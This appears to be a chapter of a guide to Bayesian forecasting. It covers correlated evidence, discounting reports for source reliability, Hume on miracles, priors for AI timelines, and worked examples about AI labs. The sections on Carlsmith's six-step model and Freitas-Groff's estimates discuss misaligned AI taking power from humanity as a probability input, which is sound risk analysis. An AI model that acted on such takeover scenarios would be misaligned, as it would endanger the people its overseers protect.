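In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, Levin (2025) reached the opposite conclusion to the judges by multiplying only four likelihood ratios, 2.3, 20, 27 and 12, to get about 14,900 to 1 in favour of a lab leak. The first ratio is for an outbreak in China, and Levin correctly calculates the second, for an outbreak in Wuhan, given that the outbreak was in China. The third is for early patients with no known link to the market, and the fourth is for patients who sold goods there. In the summary, Levin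 calculates both given an outbreak in Wuhan, but doesn't calculate the fourth given the third. The two patterns probably depend on each other, since both reflect how doctors looked for cases. If allowing for this reduced the fourth ratio from 12 to 2, the total would be about 2,500 to 1.

Dependence can't explain all the disagreement. In *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman declined to say whether Levin was right. He thought the likelihoods were a bigger problem than the priors, because it was unclear what should count as data and because "lab leak" and its rivals each cover many stories. A commenter, Michael Weissman, who has published his own analysis, pointed out that Levin had tested only the version in which the virus came from animals at the market. A large ratio against that version is weaker evidence against an animal origin in general.

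The judges' verdicts are also a weak test of Bayesian calculation, because both judges treated the numbers as a supplement to their ordinary reasoning, and Stansifer doubted that the calculation was an appropriate method at all. As a better test, Alexander suggested training five people in Rootclaim's method and seeing whether they independently reach similar answers. Agreement would show that the method is repeatable, but people with the same teacher could also make the same mistakes.

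### The Analytica model of AI risk

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 is also a product of probabilities, one for each of six steps: advanced AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible, people have strong reasons to build it, aligning it proves hard, misaligned systems do great damage, they take power from humanity, and that loss of power causes an existential catastrophe. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, as the chain rule requires.

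The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built an interactive model of this argument in Analytica, a program that represents variables as a diagram of nodes and arrows. Users can enter their own values for the six probabilities or choose those of experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report. They can also average the result with estimates from broader comparisons, such as the record of past predictions of catastrophe, using weights they choose.

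The model also accepts a range of values for each step. Widening the ranges around Carlsmith's numbers lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, but hardly changes the average risk, which is the number to use as a probability.

The average stays steady because the model treats uncertainty about each step as independent of uncertainty about the others. Suppose two steps each have a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. If the two probabilities are independent, the average probability that both steps happen is 50% × 50%, or 25%. But suppose one unknown fact, such as how hard AI is to control, makes the probabilities either both low or both high. The chance of both steps is then either 1% or 81%, an average of 41%. If the first step happens, control is probably hard, so the probability of the second should rise from 50% to 82%.

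Forecasters can allow for this when they judge each step, but it is difficult. At a workshop on the model, participants noticed that "alignment is hard" covers very different situations. Every advanced system might be misaligned, or some might be trustworthy and help defend against the rest. Earlier accidents might have put governments on guard, or there might have been no warning. To give one probability for the next step, participants had to imagine all these situations and average over them. A network could give each factor its own node, but someone would then have to fill in many more tables.

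### Cheaper corrections

With ten yes-or-no items of evidence and no simplifying structure, a complete table would need 1,023 probabilities under the hypothesis and another 1,023 under the alternative. The chain rule needs only two per item, the same number as simple multiplication, because it leaves out combinations that didn't occur. But these probabilities are harder to estimate, since few people could say how likely the tenth item is given the hypothesis and the other nine.

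An easier method is to group items that share a cause, estimate how likely each whole group is under each hypothesis, and multiply likelihood ratios only across groups. For the company, the forecaster estimates how often firms that go bankrupt show all three warning signs, and how often other firms do. The correct answers are 27% and 4.7%, so two estimates are enough to get the right ratio of 5.9. A cruder version counts only one item from each group.

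Another option is to multiply all the ratios and then shrink the total. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a standard formula for measurements whose errors follow a bell curve:

number of independent items = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here k is the number of items and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten items with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.7 independent ones. The company's warning signs have a correlation of about 0.25 once we know whether it went bankrupt, so under the formula the three signs count as two independent ones.

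| Method | Likelihood ratio | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all three ratios | 33 | 79% |
| Shrink three signs to two | 10 | 54% |
| Count one sign only | 3.2 | 26% |
| Use the network, or judge the group as a whole | 5.9 | 40% |

Shrinking helps here but corrects too little, because the signs are yes-or-no facts with one cause, not measurements with bell-curve errors. Counting only one sign corrects too much, but it comes closer to the right ratio than multiplying the ratios for all three.

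Shao and colleagues measured the loss from counting several reports from one source as a single report. When each report was right 65% of the time, three agreeing reports from one source carried as much evidence as 3 independent reports if their errors were uncorrelated, 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and 1 if they were copies. They then told language models to count only the first report from each source. With uncorrelated errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in that condition, but it did better when the reports were copies. Counting only one report per source therefore works well for near-copies, but it discards useful evidence when the reports only partly overlap.

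For most forecasts, judging each group as a whole is the best use of effort. A network is worth the extra work when evidence will keep arriving, or when a later discovery could explain away several items at once, as the swimmer's medicine did. Before doing either, a forecaster can calculate the answer twice, once with every ratio and once with one item per group. If the items overlap, the right answer will usually lie between the two. For the company, the two answers are 26% and 79%. A lender who refuses loans when the risk of bankruptcy is above 20% can refuse this one without further analysis, but a lender whose threshold is 50% needs a better estimate.

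## Discounting reports for the reliability of their sources

Forecasters rarely see an event themselves. Their evidence is usually a report that, for example, a company has signed a contract or an official has resigned. The report and the event have different likelihood ratios, because a report can appear when the event did not happen. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, blame confusion between the report and the event for "no end of difficulties" in earlier studies of witnesses.

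### The likelihood ratio of a report

The likelihood ratio of a report depends on four numbers. Let a be the probability of the event if the hypothesis is true, and b its probability if the hypothesis is false. The hit rate, h, is the probability that the source reports the event if it happened. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that the source reports the event if it didn't happen.

A report can come about in two ways: the event happens and the source reports it, or the event doesn't happen and the source reports it anyway. Adding the two gives each likelihood:

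P(report | H) = ha + f(1 − a)

P(report | not-H) = hb + f(1 − b)

**likelihood ratio of the report = [ha + f(1 − a)] / [hb + f(1 − b)]**

Johnson's *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (1974) takes this breakdown from a 1971 paper by David Schum and Wesley DuCharme on the impact and reliability of evidence.

Suppose a firm that is about to launch a phone has a 90% chance of having signed a factory contract by now, and a firm that isn't has a 10% chance. The contract then has a likelihood ratio of 9. A blogger reports 80% of such contracts, but when there is no contract, he still reports one 20% of the time. The probability that he reports a contract is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% if the launch is coming and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% if it isn't, so his report has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. From a prior of 20%, seeing the contract would raise the probability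 of a launch to 69%, but the blogger's report raises it only to 42%.

If h is larger than f, the ratio can't exceed h/f, which is 4 for this blogger. The numerator is an average of h and f, so it is at most h, and the denominator is at least f. The ratio reaches h/f only when the event is certain under the hypothesis and impossible otherwise, as with the taxicab witness.

False alarms usually weaken a report more than misses do. The blogger's report would have a likelihood ratio of 3.3 if he never missed a contract, and 4.3 if he still missed a fifth of them but halved his false alarms.

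Multiplying the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f by the same number leaves h/f unchanged, so a report from a source who seldom speaks can be as informative as one from a source who often does. Schum and Martin make this point with signal detection theory, which separates how well people perceive something from how willing they are to report it. A sharp-eyed but excitable witness might have a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 19%, while a short-sighted witness who speaks only when sure might have rates of 15% and 3%. Both have an h/f of 5, so their reports deserve the same weight.

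The formula also depends on the actual values of a and b, not just their ratio. An event with probabilities of 40% and 10% has a likelihood ratio of 4, as does one with probabilities of 4% and 1%. But the blogger's report has a ratio of 1.7 for the first event and only 1.09 for the second, because nearly all his reports of such a rare event would be false alarms.

### Chains of testimony

Suppose a second blogger repeats 80% of the first one's stories and, when the first has written nothing, publishes such a story 20% of the time. The first blogger's report takes the place of the event, so the formula applies again with a = 74% and b = 26%.

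| Evidence | Probability if a launch is coming | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a launch, from a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contract itself | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| First blogger | 74% | 26% | 2.8 | 42% |
| Second blogger, repeating the first | 64% | 36% | 1.8 | 31% |
| Third blogger, repeating the second | 59% | 41% | 1.4 | 26% |

Each link multiplies the gap between the two probabilities by h − f, which is 0.6 here, so the gap shrinks from 80 points to 48, then 29, then 17.

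Schum and Martin found that a weak link reduces the value of the evidence equally wherever it comes in the chain, provided each link depends only on the one before it. A reliable report of weak evidence is then worth no more than an unreliable report of strong evidence. For example, swapping the blogger's 80% and 20% with the contract's 90% and 10% still gives a likelihood ratio of 2.8. The results match exactly only when each link errs equally often in both directions, but the chain's likelihood ratio never exceeds that of its weakest link.

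Hearsay adds another source of error. If a witness says that a friend saw the defendant, the friend may have been mistaken, or may never have claimed to see the defendant. A forecaster needs a false-alarm rate for both the friend's sighting and the witness's report.

### When honesty depends on the hypothesis

So far h and f have been the same whether or not the hypothesis is true. Often they aren't. A witness may place the defendant at the scene because he committed the crime himself, which is possible only if the defendant is innocent. The formula then needs separate rates, h₁ and f₁ if the hypothesis is true and h₀ and f₀ if it is false:

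likelihood ratio = [h₁a + f₁(1 − a)] / [h₀b + f₀(1 − b)]

Suppose the probability that the defendant was at the scene is 90% if he is guilty and 10% if he is innocent. If he is guilty, the witness is ordinary, and would place him at the scene 80% of the time if he was there and 20% of the time if he was not. If he is innocent, the witness has something to hide and would place him there 90% of the time whether or not he was there. The probability of the testimony is then 0.74 if he is guilty and 0.90 if he is innocent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.82. The testimony is therefore slight evidence of innocence, even though being at the scene is strong evidence of guilt.

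The same reasoning can strengthen a report. Schum and Martin confirm lawyers' intuition that testimony against a witness's own preference deserves extra weight. They also show that a refusal to answer can be more informative than the answer would have been, if other facts suggest the witness knows more than he admits.

### Hume on miracles

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asks what testimony could establish a miracle. He weighs the chance that the witness is wrong against the chance that the event happened, and resolves to "always reject the greater miracle".

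*Earman on Hume on Miracles* (Millican, 2013) compares the probability that a report is false with the prior probability of the event it describes. Suppose a kind of testimony is false with probability e, whatever it reports, and the event has prior probability m. A true report of the event then has probability m(1 − e) and a false one (1 − m)e, so the report is probably true only if e is smaller than m. A positive result from a medical test that errs once in a thousand times therefore can't establish that someone has a condition affecting one person in a million.

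But the rule fails for ordinary news. In 1967 Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, won the Grand National horse race after a pile-up. Even if 5% of BBC racing announcements were wrong, listeners were right to believe this one, although an error was more likely beforehand than a win for Foinavon. A mistaken announcer would probably have named another horse. If a mistaken announcer was equally likely to name any of the 43 losers in the field of 44, the false-alarm rate for Foinavon is 5%/43, or about 0.12%. The likelihood ratio is then about 820, which turns odds of 1 to 100 into a probability of 89%.

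Millican therefore replaces the general error rate with the probability of this particular report if the event didn't happen. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, gives the exact condition. In the notation used here, the event is more likely than not if

m > f(1 − m)/h

Hume's critic Richard Price made a similar objection using a lottery. People believe a newspaper that names ticket 11,423 as the winner, however many tickets there were. But people have reasons to invent marvels and no special reason to invent ticket 11,423. Price conceded that improbable stories may tempt people to deceive. Earman builds the best version of Hume's argument on this concession: if a miracle has a prior of 1 in 100 million, a believer is surely more likely than that to report it falsely, through self-deception or zeal.

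Several witnesses can overcome a low prior, but Millican adds that the listener must know they are independent. Ten independent witnesses, each with an h/f of 10, would have a combined ratio of ten billion. But if there is even a 1% chance that they would have agreed to tell the same story had nothing happened, the combined ratio is at most 100.

### Learning about a source from its reports

Forecasters often don't know how reliable a source is, and a surprising report is a reason both to change one's mind and to doubt the source. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model of this in 2003, which *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares with a rival. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or answers at random, saying "yes" with probability q whether or not the hypothesis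 is true. If the hypothesis has a prior of p, then after a "yes" its probability rises to p(r + (1 − r)q) / (pr + (1 − r)q). The probability that the source is reliable becomes pr / (pr + (1 − r)q), which is lower than r when p is less than q.

P(H | report) = p[r + (1 − r)q] / [pr + (1 − r)q]

P(reliable | report) = pr / [pr + (1 − r)q]

Trust in the source rises only if p is greater than q, meaning the claim was more likely to be true than a random source was to make it. The table starts with p = 30%, r = 50% and q = 50%, and adds sources with independent reliabilities.

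| Sources who have said "yes" | Probability of the hypothesis | Probability that the first source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% |
| One | 56% | 38% |
| Two | 79% | 53% |
| Three | 92% | 61% |

The first report makes the hypothesis more likely and the report's source less credible. When other sources agree, the first source's credibility rises above its original level, even though it has made no further report.

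Odd claims can even end up more credible than ordinary ones. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in *Testimony*. Suppose each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable (r = 50%), all suspects are equally likely to be guilty, and unreliable witnesses choose at random. With two suspects, the person one witness names is 75% likely to be guilty, and a second witness who agrees raises that to 90%. With 100 suspects, the probability is only 51% after one witness but 99% after two who agree, because two random guesses would rarely match.

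The weakness of the method is that listeners judge a source by whether it agrees with them. Suppose two people start with 50% trust in a source who makes a claim, and q is again 50%. The person who gave the claim a 90% chance now trusts the source 64%, while the person who gave it 5% now trusts the source 9%. If the second person was wrong about the claim, they have discounted a good source. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model they tested solves this problem. Where records exist, a better way to learn reliability is to compare a source's past claims with what happened.

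Both models also assume that a source's reliability is independent of the hypothesis. Merdes and colleagues defend this with the example of a person who repeats the claim that vaccines cause autism. Whether the claim is true could hardly affect that person's character. The assumption is much less safe when a company describes its own progress, because how well the company is doing affects its reasons to exaggerate.

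### Do people discount enough?

Johnson tested this with 22 American soldiers who had recently finished training as image interpreters. They judged which of two urns a sample of balls had come from, but learned the colours from agents who told the truth 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time. Most of the soldiers said they worked out the odds as if the report were true, then multiplied them by the agent's reliability.

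That is badly wrong. In one pair of urns, the first held 95% red balls and the second held 95% blue balls, so drawing a red ball had a likelihood ratio of 19 in favor of the first urn.

| Agent's reliability | Correct ratio for a report of one red ball | 19 multiplied by reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 19 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 17.1 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 15.2 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 11.4 |

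If an agent lies 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls by about two-thirds, but multiplying it by 0.9 removes only a tenth. The soldiers' actual answers were less extreme than the last column because they underrated the evidence from the balls. With truthful agents, their odds were generally too low. As reliability fell, their odds came down too slowly, and with the least reliable agent they were generally too high. Underinference and insufficient discounting partly cancelled, so a forecaster who corrects only the first no longer has the two errors offsetting each other.

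Johnson suggested asking people to list what might have happened other than the reported event. He didn't test the idea, but it directs attention to the false alarms that the soldiers' rule leaves out.

People also give too much weight to a second witness. Even if two bloggers investigate separately and neither copies the other, both are reporting the same contract, and the contract itself has a ratio of only 9. Two reports have a combined ratio of 5.8, not 2.8 squared, which is 8.1. Further reports bring the total closer to 9 but never past it. (Schum had worked out general formulas for several agreeing or conflicting sources with Clinton Kelly in 1973.)

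Schum and Martin asked 20 people to weigh the evidence in criminal cases that included four pairs of agreeing witnesses. When people judged each testimony as a whole, they gave the second witness about as much weight as the first. When they instead estimated the separate probabilities and a formula combined them, the second witness received roughly a sixth to two-thirds of the weight. The sample was small, but the same people avoided overweighting the second witness when they judged the same testimony in parts.

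More recent experiments are more encouraging. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, had 100 people read that three economists, one after another, were certain the stock market would crash within six months. People initially put the chance of a crash at 32% on average. After the first economist spoke, they thought a crash more likely and trusted the economist less. Their trust in the first economist recovered as the others agreed, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model. They then learned that all three had attended the same school. People sharply lowered both their trust and their estimate of a crash if the school was bad, and lowered them less if it was good. In a second experiment, also with 100 people, Madsen and colleagues did not specify the school's quality, and people still took the shared background into account.

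These experiments tested whether people adjust in the right direction, while Johnson measured how far they adjusted. Their participants were also told about the connection between the sources, whereas Enke and Zimmermann's had to notice the overlap for themselves and mostly didn't.

### A company's forecast

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely at this. How much should his announcement raise the probability that OpenAI will meet the 2028 goal?

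OpenAI's announcement is evidence of promising internal results. Suppose such results had a 70% chance if the company will succeed and a 30% chance if it won't, since promising research often disappoints. Suppose too that OpenAI would announce such a goal 90% of the time with promising results and 60% without them. The announcement's likelihood ratio is then 0.81/0.69, or 1.17, which raises a prior of 20% to 23%. If OpenAI would make the announcement only 10% of the time without promising results, the ratio would be 1.9 and the probability 33%.

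A source's wish to attract investors and staff could raise the false-alarm rate, and so could a rival's bold announcement or terms too vague for anyone to prove failure. Calling the date a goal also raises it, because missing a goal has milder consequences than being wrong about a forecast. Sincere over-optimism about good results, which honesty does not remove, belongs in b instead.

The false-alarm rate may also depend on whether the hypothesis is true. If companies have more need to impress investors when their research is struggling, the rate might be 60% for a company that will succeed and 80% for one that won't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98, so the announcement should barely change the estimate. OpenAI's record is a better guide. The target date for its research intern has passed, so people outside the company can judge whether it met that goal, if they can agree on what counts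 as an intern.

### A departing employee's warning

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Hopkins (2026) reports in the newsletter article *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

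Resigning usually costs money, which makes a cynical motive less likely but does little to rule out a sincere mistake. The false-alarm rate would be higher for someone who held the same view before joining, had a grievance against the employer, or was moving to a rival or a campaign group. Coxon's work also gave him a better view of how fast the models were improving than of everything the companies were doing about safety.

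A larger problem is that many people could have given such a warning. Suppose the leading companies employ 3,000 researchers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of resigning with a public warning if the companies are acting responsibly, and a 3 in 1,000 chance if they aren't. The probability of at least one warning is 95% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second, so the news that somebody has resigned in protest has a ratio of 1.05. The number of warnings is far more informative. Nine in a year would have a ratio of about 49 in favour of irresponsibility, and three would have a ratio of about 1/15. Both figures assume that the researchers decide independently, but one resignation may well inspire another.

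The reply from inside Anthropic is stronger testimony. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Senior staff seldom say such things about their employer, and would say them even less often if they were untrue. If the chances were 5% when true and 0.5% when untrue, h/f would be 10. But Hubinger isn't an independent witness to Coxon's wider judgement, because the two worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments.

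Even a credible report may concern an event that is only weak evidence on the question. Suppose the probability that Anthropic lacks a plan at this stage is 90% if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and 70% if it isn't. Hubinger's statement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 for catastrophe, and even proof that there was no plan would have a ratio of only 1.29.

Hopkins also emphasized that nobody at Anthropic had denied Coxon's accusation, but only a day had passed since the post. Companies often avoid public arguments with people who have just left, whether or not the accusations are fair, so a day of silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

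### A leak through the press

In December 2025 the technology publication The Information reported on a leaked memo in which Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. In it he also told staff that a model due the following week was ahead of Google's Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. A reader who wanted to know whether the new model was better had to rely on the tests, Altman's account of them, the leaker, and the journalists.

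Suppose the internal tests would favour the new model 80% of the time if it was better and 30% of the time if it wasn't, because companies tend to test what their own models do well. The likelihood ratio is then 2.7. Suppose also that Altman would write the sentence 90% of the time if the tests supported it, and 30% of the time if they didn't, because he wanted to steady worried staff. The ratio falls to 1.6. If the press would report half of such memos and invent or garble one 2% of the time, the ratio stays at about 1.6.

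In this example the journalists weaken the evidence very little, and most of the loss comes from the memo's author. If the reporter hadn't seen the memo and had relied on one anonymous person's memory of it, the false-alarm rate at the last link might be 20%, and the likelihood ratio would then be 1.3. That rate also rises when the leaker wants to influence a negotiation or a share price, or when an editor turns a cautious sentence into a more definite headline. Executives who expect their memos to leak may write them for the public, which raises the false-alarm rate at Altman's link instead.

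Other outlets soon carried the story. Their reports made it more certain that Altman wrote the sentence if they obtained the memo separately, but added almost nothing if they copied The Information. Even a reader who was completely sure of the memo's wording would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 for the claim that the model was better. To get a higher ratio, the reader would have had to wait a week for the release and look at tests by people outside OpenAI.

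## Published AI forecasts that start from an explicit prior

Published forecasts about AI seldom show the whole calculation from prior to posterior. Some give a careful prior and leave readers to weigh the evidence. Others give a starting and a final probability, from which readers can work out the likelihood ratio. Tom Davidson's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive shows the most of this calculation, because it works out how much one piece of evidence, the decades without success, should lower the estimate.

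### Why Laplace's rule fails

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built human-level AI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should have assigned in 2021 to human-level AI arriving by the end of 2036.

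A natural first attempt uses Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and adds one success and one failure to the record. The same correction kept the ratio finite in the example of the bills. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the probability for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failure in all 16 years from 2021 through 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 65/81, which leaves a 20% chance of success.

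Laplace's rule sets the probability too high at the start, giving 1/2 before any failures. By this rule, the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 should have put the probability of human-level AI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. People already knew then that ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Davidson compares the mistake to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about one more month, when most buildings last far longer.

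The early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial. The probability of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. By 2020 the trial length hardly matters, since monthly trials also give 20% for 2036. Fixing the estimate therefore requires lowering the starting probability rather than redefining the trial.

### Davidson's formula

Davidson's replacement has four inputs:

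- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, judged before anyone has failed. His central figure is 1/300 a year.
- The number of virtual successes sets how fast failures lower the estimate. He mostly uses 1.
- The start date determines how many failures to count. He mostly uses 1956.
- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research.

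If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the next trial succeeds with probability

1 / (N + n/v)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 years pass without success. The probability then falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/1,100 with a tenth of one, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson thought the drop to 1/1,100 was an overreaction and the drop to 1/110 was too small, and he preferred to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

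One virtual success also makes the arithmetic simple. The next trial then fails with probability (N − 1 + n)/(N + n), the one after that with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied, each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

**chance of no success in the next m trials = (N − 1 + n) / (N − 1 + n + m)**

With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 363/379, so the chance of human-level AI by 2036 is 4.2%. Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's 65/81 again.

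With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and no failures yet, the formula gives a 25% chance of success within the first 100 years and a 50% chance within the first 299.

The 64 years of failure lowered the yearly probability only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of success in a 16-year period only from 5.1% to 4.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, the failures made even less difference, and the chance of success by 2036 is 1.5%. Someone who gives a figure that low must have had reason to think, before anyone tried, that the task would probably take many centuries, because the failures since 1956 don't lower the estimate enough to justify it.

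### Where 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson took the first-trial probability from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 on a cautious reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or perhaps below 1/300 |
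| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He considered the first class the most relevant. It includes 11 projects with a median completion time of 75 years, but he had picked projects that succeeded, and he tried to allow for that by interpreting the data cautiously. The conjectures have the best data, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building human-level AI. He called all four arguments weak and said that a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

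That uncertainty matters more than any other. Across Davidson's preferred range for the first-trial probability, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, the chance by 2036 goes from 1.5% to 8.9%. (In its guide to the report, Epoch AI gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but that is his calendar-year result for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would give 15%.)

The start date has less effect than one might expect. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, raises Davidson's estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would cut it to 0.22%, but that calculation gives an ancient year the same weight as a modern one. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 trials, and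 the estimate was about 3%.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A year in which a field doubles in size presumably offers a better chance of success than a year in which it doesn't grow. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. He set the new first-trial probability so that the results would match those of the calendar version if the field grew by 4.3% a year, the average for American research. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which means more trials per year and raises the estimate for 2036 to 8%.

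Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop a single AI system as a trial. A tenfold increase contains about 231 such trials, and he expected several tenfold increases by 2036 as computing became cheaper and companies spent more. This version gives 15%, partly because he also put weight on a late start date.

His overall forecast combines all these versions.

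| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start date of 2000 instead of 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researchers' work | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on human-level AI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
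| **Human-level AI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **Human-level AI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson chose the weights by intuition, then updated them by Bayes' rule, using an explicit likelihood ratio. Suppose someone gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1,000. The chance of 64 straight failures is 99/163, or 61%, under the first and 999/1,063, or 94%, under the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.65, which lowers the weight on 1/100 from 50% to 39% and the chance of human-level AI by 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%.

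The same step applies to the possibility that human-level AI is impossible, in which case failure is certain. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 years of failure raise the probability of impossibility only from 20% to 23%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, they would raise it to 67%. Davidson took this as a reason to avoid such high first-trial probabilities, because 64 years of failure shouldn't come close to proving that a technology is impossible.

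### The evidence Davidson left out

Davidson deliberately ignored everything that AI systems can do. In an appendix to the full report, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published, he lists evidence that could change the estimate. The gap between the AI of 2021 and human abilities should lower the probability for the next few years. Expert surveys and his colleague Ajeya Cotra's forecast based on computing power should raise the probability for the coming decades. Economic trends could raise or lower it. He gives no likelihood ratios for this evidence, so forecasters who use it have to supply their own.

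He does quantify one adjustment, for a reader who is sure that human-level AI won't arrive by the end of 2025. The central estimate for 2036 then falls from 8% to 4.6%. In the calendar version it falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because only 11 of the 16 years remain, and five more years of failure are very little evidence about how hard the problem is.

Some readers object that "first trial" has no clear meaning, because nobody completed an attempt at human-level AI in 1956 and a year of research then had little in common with one in 2020. Inventions also tend to become possible only once other things exist. An inventor in ancient Greece had no chance of making an electric light, but by the late nineteenth century several people had made one. The yearly chance of inventing it started at zero and rose, whereas in Davidson's basic model the estimated chance is highest in the first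 year and falls with every failure.

Davidson anticipated part of this objection. He built versions of his model in which researchers must solve several separate problems, so the yearly chance of success starts near zero, climbs for decades and then slowly declines. Keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%, he found a 5.4% chance by 2036 with two problems and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% in the basic model. But these versions assume that nobody knows how many problems remain. If three independent problems were known to be unsolved, and each had the 20% chance of a solution by 2036 that Laplace's rule gives, the chance of solving all three by then would be 0.8%.

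He also pointed out that one can ignore the trials and treat the formula as a curve for how long the project will take. A forecaster would then choose N by asking how likely success was within a century of starting. This resolves the objection to the term "first trial", but not the objection to the curve's shape. Someone who thinks the missing prerequisites have recently become available can't express that belief with any of the four inputs. They have to treat it as case-specific evidence and estimate its likelihood ratio.

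### Freitas-Groff's priors for extinction

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff looked for base rates for a different question, whether AI more capable than people will cause human extinction. This has never happened, so he collected loosely similar cases. The table shows his estimates of the risk over 50 years.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
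|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more intelligent or invasive species appeared | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Other proposed threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Threatening inventions of the past | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Accidents involving current AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Overall, using his weights | 3.75% | 0.032% |

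Freitas-Groff summarises the results as a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% to 4%. He gave the most weight to the extinct species, followed by the other threats to humanity.

The two overall figures come from the same data. High estimates dominate an arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average. A geometric mean averages on the log scale, so very low estimates affect it as much as very high ones. For example, 10% and 0.001% have an arithmetic mean of 5% and a geometric mean of about 0.1%. Moving from Freitas-Groff's geometric mean up to the arithmetic mean would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 120. If the forecaster believes that one of the classes gives the right risk, but doesn't know which, the arithmetic mean is the correct prior. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining several people's rough guesses at the same number.

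His choices within each class matter as much. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a base rate of 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as he knew the others had caused no extinctions, so the average for great apes is 6.25%. The average across about 450 primate species is 0.11%.

The figures for past inventions have the same fault that Davidson found in Laplace's rule. Freitas-Groff used a prior equivalent to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, which gives the first threatening invention a 50% chance of wiping out humanity. Even after seven such inventions without extinction, the rule gives 6.25% for the eighth. He acknowledges that these estimates depend heavily on the prior because nobody has observed human extinction.

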